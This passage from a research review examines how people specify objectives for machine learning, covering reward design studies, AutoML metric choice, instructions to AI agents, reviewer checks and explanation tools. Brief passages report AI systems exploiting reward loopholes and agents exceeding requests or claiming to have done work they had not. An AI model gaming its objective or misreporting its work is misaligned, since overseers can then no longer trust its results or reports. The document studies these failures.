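| | Thirsty, then drink | 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| | **Whole cycle** | **11** | **0.73** | **8.0** |

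Staying at the water earns 0.73 per step and feeding earns 0.43, so a good learner will stay at the water and starve. By the true measure, a creature that feeds is fed on 10 of every 22 steps, while one that stays at the water is never fed.

For simplicity, the table gives later rewards the same weight as early ones and leaves out the 200-step limit and the fourth state (fed but thirsty), which lasts at most one step per trip. It also assumes that the creature never gets thirsty on the way to the food, which overstates what the feeding cycle earns. If the creature can get thirsty from the first step after the drink, and turns back when it does, feeding earns only about 0.24 a step. Even if the fourth state earns a full 1.0, feeding earns only about 0.31 a step, so staying at the water still earns much more.

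Changing the 0.9 to 0 fixes the reward. Feeding then earns 0.18 a step and staying at the water earns −0.09. With the stricter rule for thirst, feeding earns only −0.06, but that is still more than staying at the water earns. The change doesn't alter the order of the three states, so an author who checks only that better states have higher values would approve both versions.

About 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the creature to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant's reward, $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$, has this flaw. It works when the food and water are close together, but when they are far apart the best policy is to stay hungry by the water. Knowing about the flaw was not enough to avoid it, because whether a value is too high depends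 on distances and probabilities that few people will work out in their heads.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Participants tried about four rewards each, and often changed the algorithm or its settings at the same time. Booth and colleagues asked whether this trial and error had produced rewards that worked only with a particular learner, which they call overfitting. They used three standard algorithms to retest all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm.

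This test is easy to fail. "Clearly" meant a difference of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps in an episode of 200, and participants failed if any discarded reward beat their final choice by that much with any of the three algorithms. Some gaps were much larger, though. With one of the algorithms, one participant's discarded reward kept the creature fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward.

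A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the creature did on the true measure, then changed only the discount factor, which controls how much the learner values later rewards, and ranked them again. The two rankings agreed at only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between pairs of algorithms, tested on 107 rewards, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So a good result from one training run is weak evidence that the reward is right.

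Trial and error is nevertheless the normal way to work. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used it to refine their most recent reward. It does catch some faults, and seven of the 24 had changed the reward to close a loophole they had seen the program exploit. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching what the trained program did, which can reveal a creature stuck at the water much faster than a rising score can.

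Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, found similar difficulties in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, set eight weights in a reward function. They had 15 pairs of video clips, each with a note of which landing a domain expert preferred, and could adjust the weights until they were satisfied. Six also had an alignment score, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had tested in the Hungry Thirsty world. The five without the score changed their weights about 50 times on average, and the craft trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. The standard error was 20 points, so with five people, one reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. The 20% is a very rough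 figure because the group was so small, but the result shows that qualified people can tune a reward extensively and still fail.

### People without AI training

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise find it easier to describe the result they want than to assign points. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward, each of which should reproduce the behaviour. For the goal, they listed facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for actions taken while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

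The researchers expected goals to be easier to write than rewards, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake in the goals was to include something that was true only during the task, when participants were supposed to describe only the final state. In the suitcase video, for example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts it down at the end. No plan can then satisfy the whole list.

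Rani and colleagues then ran two variants with new participants.

| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts and no actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The first variant is especially relevant to interface design. It kept the same form and only highlighted a change in the world, and most of the goals were then correct. Five people are too few to measure the effect's size, and the rewards improved as well, so some of the gain may be due to chance or to a more capable group. But the highlighting addressed the exact mistake people had been making, which makes it more plausible that the display helped.

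In the original version, people specified rewards correctly more often than goals, but 87% found goals easier to specify. Rewards also took about 80% longer to write and felt like more work. Choosing the form users preferred would therefore have led to more errors.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, in which they saw a correct objective and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. These scores are only loosely comparable with those for writing, because choosing from three options is easier than filling in a blank form, and guessing alone would score 33%. Still, the results suggest that software could help by showing people what their objective would lead to and asking whether that is what they meant.

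These results don't contradict the experts' poor performance in Hungry Thirsty, because the tasks were different. In Rani and colleagues' tasks, nothing happened by chance and the robot could not get stuck in a loop, so the experts' worst mistake, rewarding the creature for staying where it is, could not arise.

### Choosing a metric for a real model

People who build predictive models for their own use face a different problem, because nobody gives them the true measure. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed 14 such people and 10 consultants who help them, and surveyed 98 more. The model builders included a botanist, an artist and several managers, but most were software engineers, so few had trouble with the programming. None had a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics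 or AI.

Almost all of them treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. In several cases, someone put a model into use once its accuracy "looked good", without realising that it might be biased or fail on new data. None of the non-experts mentioned overfitting, and all the interviewees were sure their models were valid. Yang, Suh and colleagues don't report how many of the models were faulty, so we can't calculate a catch rate from these accounts. Accuracy was sometimes an adequate measure. One developer's model recognised household sounds, such as the ding of a microwave, and worked only in his own home, which was all he needed.

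Many non-experts started from a dataset they happened to have and turned their wish directly into a prediction task in which the program, given X, should return Y. Most of the consultants, by contrast, considered choosing the right problem the hardest part of the job, and some spent up to two months on it. One, building a classifier for user feedback, interviewed several levels of a company's management to learn how they would use the results, and based her evaluation criteria on their answers. Another asked a client how much money they would save if a model predicted 20% of machine failures, and whether 10% would be enough to justify more investment. Questions like these connect the metric to the real goal before anyone trains a model, but an AutoML form with fields only for a target column and a metric omits them.

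People can keep relying on accuracy even after some teaching. In *What are they not telling me?*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave 20 beginners a two-hour tutorial in Weka, the collection of algorithms that Auto-WEKA searches. They covered confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of error, and asked participants to think about bias in the data. In interviews, many participants spoke thoughtfully about race, gender and unreliable data, but when they had to choose a model, they took the one with the highest accuracy.

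That choice was not necessarily wrong in the exercise, because the main practice dataset had 50 flowers of each of three species, and accuracy is a reasonable metric when the classes are equal in size. More worryingly, some participants wanted to remove outliers because they lowered the score, and one said that you should "always exclude them". If the outliers are genuine cases, removing them makes the test easier than real use, as in the autism study that left out borderline cases.

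Cinca and colleagues also asked participants to talk through how they would build a model that predicts whether a shared-bike trip will be short, medium or long. Fifteen of the 20 described a process the researchers considered sound. A sound description had to cover the size and cleaning of the data, the choice of features, the split into training and test sets, cross-validation, and the tuning and comparison of algorithms. It did not have to include asking what the prediction was for, so a beginner could pass by describing almost exactly the work that AutoML already automates.

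Professionals question their objectives, but partly for reasons that can make the match with the real goal worse. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose the target for a model. Many wanted to predict something they could not observe directly, such as how much care a patient needs or how authentic a student's writing is. They had to build a stand-in from the available data, and they judged it by five criteria: validity (whether it captures the real goal), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources it requires. If a stand-in failed one of these criteria, they might replace it or combine several outcomes into one target.

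A target must be predictable to be useful, but a more predictable target can be less valid. The hospital algorithm in the previous section, for example, predicted medical costs well and health needs badly. A team that drops a target because models score poorly on it, and keeps another because they score well, is in effect searching over objectives by hand, guided by the score. The final score will then look good partly because the team chose a target that was easy to predict.

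Guerdan and colleagues know of only two systems designed to help with this step, while many tools support the work that follows. Some evidence suggests that people make a similar compromise with newer products. When practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), who evaluate products built on language models, were unsure about metrics, they used fewer and kept those they could act on. That probably makes the results more useful day to day, but the evaluation can then leave out goals that are hard to act on.

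### How far the grid world carries over to AutoML

Nobody has measured how often AutoML users choose the wrong metric. The 53% from Hungry Thirsty is not an estimate of that rate, because the two tasks differ in ways that could make it higher or lower.

The experts' typical mistake is possible because a creature's actions determine which states it reaches next, so it can collect the same small reward again and again. Ordinary AutoML doesn't work this way. A model that predicts deposit sign-ups gets a fixed table of customers, and its predictions don't change which customers are in the table. AutoML users also choose from a list of established metrics, which leaves less room for error than inventing four numbers, as long as the list includes a suitable metric.

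Accuracy can mislead in a related way, though. Giving one point for each correct answer seems fair for a single customer, but it rewards the bank's model that always answers "no". Like the creature's reward, accuracy gives each case a sensible value, and the problem is how often an optimiser can collect it. In both tasks, the author can find the problem by working out what the lowest-effort behaviour would score.

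In another respect, the grid world was easier than AutoML, because its real goal was a number that the software could compute and plot, and participants had it in writing. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure is hard to define in many settings. The bank's marketing manager has to decide whether the goal is sign-ups, profit or customers who stay, and may have data on only one. The interviews by Guerdan and by Yang, Suh and their colleagues suggest that many objectives go wrong when people choose the goal and how to measure it, which participants in the grid world did not have to do.

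So the experiment is better evidence about how people make mistakes than about how often they do. It shows that trained people can write a wrong objective even when they know the right one, and that a successful trial run may not reveal the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which describes cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives, similarly reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. It advises treating a new objective as untrusted even after extensive experiments.

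### Written instructions for AI agents

When an AI agent builds the model, part of the objective is usually written in plain language, as in the page of instructions for an autoresearch agent. This lets people express goals that don't fit into a metric, but also makes it easy to leave something out without noticing.

People leave things out even when they have the full requirements in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey complete instructions to a system through a chat window. They passed on everything only 34% of the time. Someone who is still working out what they want would probably do worse.

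A capable model can meet some requirements that the user leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each included only half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the language models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about bad weather. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones may guess better. But users are also least likely to notice that a conditional requirement is missing, because a few trial runs may never trigger it.

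Adding every requirement to the prompt did not reliably help. Performance fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer, because the models struggled to follow so many instructions at once. But when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An instruction file that works this month may therefore stop working after a model update if it relies on the current model to guess requirements it leaves out.

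Guessing is riskier when an agent can change things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent set-ups on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. It varied how clearly the instructions described the intent and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect, so users can't count on an agent to be more careful when a mistake could do more damage. A comparable instruction in a model-building project would be to "clean up the data" without saying which files the agent may alter.

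Users may also find the worst results of a vague instruction hard to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user had not expected, for example by exceeding the request or claiming to have done something it hadn't. They sorted such complaints from Reddit into 23 categories and showed example scenarios to 73 experienced users of AI agents. The users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible did. The study collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could spot a failure in a real run. People who had experienced a failure must have noticed it at least once, so their ratings may make such failures seem easier to catch than they are.

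## What AutoML users check before they accept a model

When the search ends, AutoML recommends a model with a good score, and the reviewer has to decide whether to use it. If the objective was wrong at the start, it is still wrong, and this is the last chance to notice before the model affects anyone. Interviews with people who use AutoML at work show what they check before accepting a model, and laboratory studies show how different displays change people's opinion of it. Almost none of this research tested whether people can spot a wrong objective, but some of it is close enough to be useful.

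### Checks that users describe

Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work for tasks such as detecting fraud and predicting how patients respond to drugs. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 data workers and managers, of whom eight were active users and 11 had no plans to use AutoML. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users in healthcare, finance, technology and other fields. Interviews like these show which checks people make, but not how often they make them or how well the checks work.

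The most laborious check is to build a second model by hand. Many of the people Xin and colleagues interviewed did the same modelling work themselves alongside the tool, to understand its results and correct its errors. This can reveal a poor search or an unreliable score. One data scientist's tool reported about 94% accuracy, but when the team ran the model outside it, the accuracy was far lower. They spent hours trying to find out how the model was built, and the data scientist eventually went back to building models by hand.

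A hand-built model is less useful for checking the objective. If both models learn from the same label and are scored on the same metric, they share any fault in that label or metric. An analyst at the hospital that predicted medical costs could have built a second cost model, found that it agreed with the first, and felt reassured. But working by hand forces people to look at the data, and they may notice a column the model should not be given. Six of the 16 participants went back to fully manual work for their most important projects, where they had to be able to justify how the model reached its decisions.

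A quicker check is to compare the new model with the one already in use. A software engineer in finance told Sun and colleagues that her company scores customers with its existing credit model and then with the AutoML model, and treats a large difference as a sign of trouble. This will catch a broken pipeline, but if the old model had the wrong objective, a new model with the right one will look suspicious and one with the same wrong objective will pass.

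Most users also look at the metrics, and depend on which ones the platform shows. One data scientist remembered a platform that reported only precision for classification tasks, which is the share of flagged cases that are positive. In the earlier example with 200 ill patients among 10,000, a model that flags only ten people, all of them ill, has a precision of 100% but misses the other 190. An engineer at a social network also inspects the learning curves, which plot the score on training, validation and test data during training. These can show that a model has memorised its training data, but a model that is learning the wrong label can have perfect curves.

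Another of Sun and colleagues' interviewees could deploy a new model automatically whenever its results passed a threshold. Nobody reviews a model deployed this way, so the metric has to be right.

Some people check whether the results make sense. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said that executives hoped automated insights would lead to life-changing discoveries, while staff used them to check that their results "made common sense". Another pointed out that a person can see when a forecast is clearly wrong. Such checks catch gross errors, but not a skew like the one in the hospital's risk scores. A third worried that people would make "horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them".

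Charts play a smaller part in these checks than one might expect. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, who work for the data-visualisation company Tableau, asked specifically about charts. Many of their interviewees made little use of them because good charts took too long to produce and slowed the automation down. When people did make charts, it was often to explain results to executives or clients. Sun and colleagues heard much the same from the engineer in finance, who draws charts by hand for clients but thinks her own team can manage with whatever the platform provides. Charts made to persuade clients that a model works are unlikely to reveal its faults.

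### Who checks the goal

Users can make all of these checks without examining the goal. Xin and colleagues listed the tasks that each of their 16 participants described. Eleven left the tuning of settings to the tool. Only four mentioned turning a business requirement into a machine-learning objective, and all four did it by hand. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but the low count at least suggests that the objective gets little attention. The chief technology officer of a small software company told the researchers that what business colleagues mean by "accuracy" is often very different from what any standard metric measures. Before reporting a number, the officer had to agree with many of them on what it should measure.

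A research manager at a Chinese technology company told Sun and colleagues that his team builds models for traditional industries, including models to optimise supply chains. A company needs to hold a reasonable level of stock, but neither AutoML nor a data scientist can determine what level is reasonable, so the team has to ask people in the industry and write their answer into the objective. He called this the hardest and most valuable part of the job.

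One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees described a simple way to do something similar. When starting with a new client, the team runs a default model, shows the client the first results, and uses the reaction to refine the model or build something else. People who know the real goal therefore see the output before anyone has put much work into the model. This fits Lindauer and colleagues' argument that people often discover what they want only after seeing some results. Of the practices in the three studies, this one seems the most likely to expose a wrong objective, but nobody has measured how often it does.

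### Displays that raise trust

In *Trust in AutoML*, the best-known laboratory study of AutoML displays, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) first watched four graduate students try four commercial tools. All four were unsure what the tools were doing, and one reported having no idea what had happened to the data. The researchers then designed two extra displays to explain this. One showed how the values in each input column were distributed, with a written explanation. The other was a diagram of how the tool created new features from the existing columns.

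Twenty students with some experience of machine learning took part in the main experiment. They read printed packets about a run of IBM's AutoAI that had produced four candidate models for deciding on loan applications. Each student read two packets in random order. The basic packet included the usual metrics, a confusion matrix and a ranking of the features by importance, and the other added one of the two new displays. After each packet, the students rated their trust in the tool and said whether they would deploy any of the four models.

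With the extra display, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and self-rated understanding from 3.6 to 4.0. The share of participants who would deploy a model rose from 15% to 80%. Results did not clearly differ between the two displays. Each participant saw both kinds of packet, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but the effect is very large.

The models were the same in both packets. The displays therefore made people much more willing to use a model without making it any better, and whether that is good depends on whether the models deserved to be used. We can treat a refusal to deploy any of the four models as a flag, and work out what the results would mean in each case:

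| Packet | Refused all four models | If the models were sound | If the objective was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 of 20 | False-alarm rate of 85% | Catch rate of 85% |
| With an extra display | 4 of 20 | False-alarm rate of 20% | Catch rate of 20% |

The researchers did not establish whether any of the models was faulty, so the experiment can't show whether the display helped people get over a groundless suspicion of sound models or led most of them to abandon a correct decision about models with the wrong objective. Anything that makes people more comfortable with every model leads them to reject fewer sound models but also to catch fewer faulty ones, so trust can go up while the catch rate goes down. To help people detect faults, a display has to lower trust in the faulty models more than in the sound ones, which a study can measure only if it includes both.

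Participants were judging models for loan approval, but the data came from the Census-Income dataset, whose standard version records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the study kept that label, the models were predicting income, which is a debatable proxy for loan repayment. Sixteen of the 20 participants were ready to deploy a model, and Drozdal and colleagues do not report asking whether anyone had noticed the possible mismatch.

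The same 20 students ranked 27 pieces of information, each on a card, by how much it mattered for their trust. Evaluation metrics came first and charts of model performance second. The meaning of each column came fourth, which is encouraging because a reviewer needs it to spot a column such as the length of a sales call. How the tool had split the data into training and test sets came 24th, even though a bad split is a common source of leaks. The researchers took the cards from what existing tools display, and no card covered whether the metric or the target suited the purpose. Participants could add their own cards, but only four did.

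So the students based their trust mainly on the score, which is the one thing that a wrong objective leaves looking good.

### Displays of the search

*ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) is a screen that shows all the models an AutoML run has tried. It groups them by algorithm and then by settings, shows the scores of each group, and lets users narrow the search while it runs. Thirteen graduate students who had never used AutoML first used ATMSeer to find a good model for a set of German credit data. They then answered questions about a run the researchers had prepared.

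The students read the display well, giving 99 correct answers out of 104 on the eight questions that had right answers. Eleven of the 13 were confident in the model they had chosen, and 12 would use the tool again. But the questions covered points such as which algorithm had scored best and which the search had tried most often. A student could answer them all without knowing what the score measured or what the model was for. The study shows that people can understand this kind of display and like it, but it didn't test whether they can detect a wrong objective.

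In a separate part of the study, two AutoML experts worked with the researchers for more than two months, and one of them did catch a flaw in the search's objective. He noticed that on one dataset the search had tried two versions of an algorithm about equally often, 27 times and 26 times, although one of them generally scored better. The search divided its effort according to the average score of each version's five best models, and these averages happened to be similar. The expert concluded that this rule was a poor reward and that he should reconsider its design.

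Here a display helped an expert notice a badly chosen objective, but that objective was the search's internal rule for dividing its effort, not the user's goal. The expert also knew how the search worked, and the screen plotted exactly the quantities that the rule affected. The same screen would not show a bank's marketing manager whether deposit sign-ups were the right thing to predict.

One of the experts in Wang and colleagues' study also used the display to steer a search, and reached a score of 0.922 after about 200 models. None of 20 unattended runs of 250 models reached 0.92. This is only one session, but it suggests that human guidance can help a search reach a higher score with fewer models. If the metric is wrong, that guidance could lead to the wrong model sooner.

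A later experiment with a richer display came closer to testing detection. The 36 participants were 16 data scientists, 11 experts in other fields and nine AutoML researchers. They first saw the result of an AutoML run in an ordinary programming notebook, then explored the same run in a tool that added performance charts, a ranking of the features, and a small, readable decision tree that imitated the chosen model.

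At the notebook stage, the researchers asked participants with little knowledge of machine learning whether they understood what the model did. These participants answered by repeating the aim of the task. Someone shown a model built to predict strokes, for example, might have said that it predicts strokes. They remained convinced that they understood the model even when the researchers challenged them, and participants with less knowledge of machine learning tended to report understanding it better. Reviewers make much the same mistake when they miss a wrong objective because they take a model's stated purpose as a description of how it behaves.

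With the full tool, most of the experts from other fields soon rejected the model the search first recommended, mainly because of the decision tree and the extra metrics. The researchers had not planted a fault or included a set of sound models for comparison, so we can't tell from these rejections how often people catch faulty models or reject sound ones. Trust in models built by AutoML rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of five over the session, even as people rejected a particular model. Everyone saw the notebook first, so practice may explain part of the change.

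Like the expert who questioned the reward rule, one of the AutoML researchers found a fault in the search by looking at a picture of it. Watching a replay, the researcher saw the search build longer and longer pipelines, as intended, and then suddenly switch to very short ones. A bug in the code was forcing it to pick the shortest pipeline. The evidence was already in the log file, but the display made it visible in under two minutes.

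### A chat that asks for examples

In *CoAutoML*, Starkova and Howley (2026) designed an interface for people who know their subject but not machine learning. They began by asking 16 self-described novices to fill in the information that an existing AutoML tool requires, including the input data, the output and the evaluation metric. None of them correctly identified the metric. One described it as a difference that shows "how close it is to an expected average". The researchers' example was about house prices, and the expected answer was root mean squared error, which measures how far predictions typically fall from the true values. The novice understood part of the idea but didn't know the name, which suggests that a form asking for technical terms can hide what people know.

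The new interface asks for knowledge that novices are more likely to have. A farmer who wants to predict crop yields, to use Starkova and Howley's example, would go through these steps:

1. The farmer uploads a table, and a language model writes down its assumptions about each column. The farmer can correct or delete them.
2. The farmer enters test cases, such as a field with a certain fertiliser and nitrogen level, along with the yield that he expects.
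3. The language model works out the prediction task and a metric from these examples, explains the task in everyday language and asks whether it is right.
4. After training, the screen shows the model's prediction for each test case next to the farmer's own figure.

Yang, Suh and colleagues proposed starting from test cases after seeing how heavily non-experts rely on accuracy. Test cases help catch a wrong label because they contain the user's own answers, whereas every metric on an ordinary results page uses the recorded labels. Suppose a doctor at the hospital had entered a patient with four chronic illnesses and low past spending, and said that this patient should rank near the top. The cost model would probably have ranked the patient much lower, and the doctor would have seen the mismatch on the screen.

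Test cases are much weaker against faults that affect only some of the data. If a share $q$ of cases would reveal the fault and the user enters $k$ cases at random, the chance that at least one reveals it is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If a fault shows up in 5% of cases, five randomly chosen test cases have only a 23% chance of including a faulty one, and ten have a 40% chance. The real chance may be lower, because people tend to think of typical cases first.

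The confirmation step also has a weakness. In Starkova and Howley's example, the chat names the target and some of the inputs and asks whether they sound right. The metric appears in a separate panel, where the user can edit it. A user who could not name a suitable metric a few minutes earlier would have difficulty noticing an unsuitable one there. A question about consequences might work better, such as whether overestimating the harvest would be worse than underestimating it.

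After using CoAutoML, participants felt confident that they could do machine-learning tasks on their own, and they said it had helped them formalise their goals. But a novice who had just confirmed the wrong task could feel the same way, so these responses don't establish that participants had confirmed the right one.

### Automation bias and automatic warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

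Both forms have solid experimental support outside AutoML. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists could see the scan each time, so the evidence against a wrong suggestion was available to them.

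Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) is the classic study of omissions. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that announced most of the important events. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

An AutoML reviewer may be in a harder position than either group, because the screen often doesn't show the evidence that an objective is wrong. The tool ranks the models and recommends the top one, which the reviewer can accept with one click. One product manager told Xin and colleagues that they had deployed a tool's best model without reading up on its details, and later had to go back to the documentation to explain the model's decisions to business colleagues.

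Not everyone is biased towards the machine, though. Sun and colleagues report that participants in healthcare tended to avoid AutoML, partly because health data are noisy and switching could be expensive. They also link this avoidance to algorithm aversion, a preference for human over automated judgement. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment in which people who gave a model feedback became less confident in it, even when the feedback had made it more accurate. Designers can't improve detection just by making people more suspicious, because confidence can evidently be too low as well as too high.

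One remedy is for the software to warn people. Some of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees wanted more guidance of this kind, and one suggested explaining the effect of an action and then displaying the prompt "are you sure you want to do this?" No one has tested whether such prompts help people notice a wrong objective, and people may learn to click through them if they appear too often.

Warnings about data leakage already exist, but they can miss serious leaks. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that AutoML flags a leak only when a column has a correlation of about 99.99% with the label. Suppose the label and a leaking column both contain only "yes" and "no", in equal numbers. Their correlation is then $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the share of rows in which they disagree, so a correlation of 0.9999 means one disagreement in 20,000 rows. If this one user's description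 is right, a column that matched the label in 99 rows out of 100 would have a correlation of only 0.98 and trigger no warning, although a model could use it to reach 99% accuracy.

Other tools examine the code instead of the columns. LeakageDetector, a plug-in for the code editor PyCharm that AlOmar and colleagues described in 2025, points out leaks in code and suggests how to remove them. It suits mistakes such as selecting features before splitting the data, but offers less protection against leaks from a column like the length of a sales call.

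The flight experiment also suggests that when a tool warns about some leaks, users may assume there are none when no warning appears, and check less carefully than they would without the tool. The data scientist at the travel company avoided this by learning where the warning stopped working and preparing the data by hand. A tool could help by listing what it has not checked, such as whether each column is available when the prediction is made.

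### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted a wrong metric or label in an AutoML tool and counted how many users noticed. We therefore can't estimate from existing studies how often users catch a wrong objective, or whether one display exposes it better than another. The studies' results on trust do show that a display can greatly change people's decisions, which makes it more important to find out whether it improves them.

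Researchers could run the experiment without much difficulty by reusing the design by Drozdal and colleagues, with packets about AutoML runs and a question about deployment, and making the objective wrong in half of the packets. The German credit data that Wang and colleagues gave their students would suit this well. Its documentation counts accepting a bad customer as five times as costly as turning away a good one, so a run that optimised plain accuracy would have a fault everyone could agree on. Participants would need a description of what the lender wanted, or they would have no basis for objecting.

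Asking "Is this the right metric?" tells participants where to look. Researchers could first ask whether participants would use the model and why, count how many mention the fault unprompted, and only then ask about the metric directly. The unprompted count would be closer to what happens at work, and the difference between the unprompted and prompted counts would show how much a simple on-screen question could help. Responses to the sound packets would show whether the direct question merely made people object to everything. Refusing a model for an unrelated reason, such as a dislike of the algorithm, should not count as catching the fault.

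Such an experiment would also need more people than these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 97 people in each group. Drozdal and colleagues had ten people for each of their two new displays. Researchers have run similar experiments on explanation tools, giving people models with known faults and recording who noticed.

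## Whether model explanations reveal that a model learned the wrong thing

Explanation tools show what a trained model relies on to make predictions. If a model recognises a hospital's scanner instead of pneumonia, its score will look fine, but an image showing which parts of the X-ray affected the prediction might reveal the fault. To test this, researchers have trained models with a known fault, shown them to people along with explanations, and recorded whether those people would still use them. Most of this work concerns images or small tables, and none of it used an AutoML tool, but it comes closer than the studies of AutoML users to measuring how often people catch a model that has learned the wrong thing.

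### How the explanations work

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it affected a prediction. For an image, the software scores each pixel and draws the scores as a heat map. The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the model's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. SHAP, a popular method for tables, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the columns. In the bank example, it could show that the length of the sales call contributed most to a customer's predicted sign-up.

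*Concept scores* measure how much a model depends on something the user names, such as stripes or a hospital tag. In a method called TCAV, the user first collects images that contain the concept. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, $z$, and a simple classifier finds the direction, $v$, in which the lists for these images differ from the lists for other images. TCAV then computes

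$$\nabla h(z) \cdot v$$

where $h$ is the model's score for a class, such as "pre-puberty". The result is positive if moving an image's numbers a little in the direction of the concept raises the score for that class.

*Rankings of influential training examples* start from one test image. For each training image, the software estimates how much the model's error on the test image would change if that training image had been given more weight in training. If a model relies on hospital tags, the ranking for a test image with a tag should put training images with tags near the top.

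Some models need no separate explanation, because people can read them directly. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one learned curve for each input:

$$F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $x_1$ might be a person's age, and $f_1$ is a curve showing how much each age adds to the prediction. The software toolkit described in *InterpretML* (2019) offers such "glassbox" models, as well as explanations for models that people cannot read.

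Model explanations looked promising partly because of a 2016 test by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. They applied LIME, an attribution method that imitates a model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model, to an image classifier. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recounts that LIME showed the classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background.

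In the second case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a readable model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the records was real, because the hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the treatment improved their chances. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent away the patients who most needed care. Anyone with medical knowledge could see that the rule for asthma was backwards.

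Adebayo and colleagues point out that when explanations have been shown to reveal that a model learned the wrong signal, the researchers often already knew about or suspected that signal. Someone reviewing a newly finished model usually doesn't suspect a particular signal.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the fault is unknown. They planted faults in models for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They did this by altering the training images of one class, either adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, the altered class was pre-puberty, so a model could learn that a tag meant pre-puberty.

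They then checked that each model had really learned the signal. Their *spurious score* for a signal and its class $j$ is

$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ for } x^{+} \;\big|\; \text{model does not predict } j \text{ for } x\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added. If a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The researchers treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

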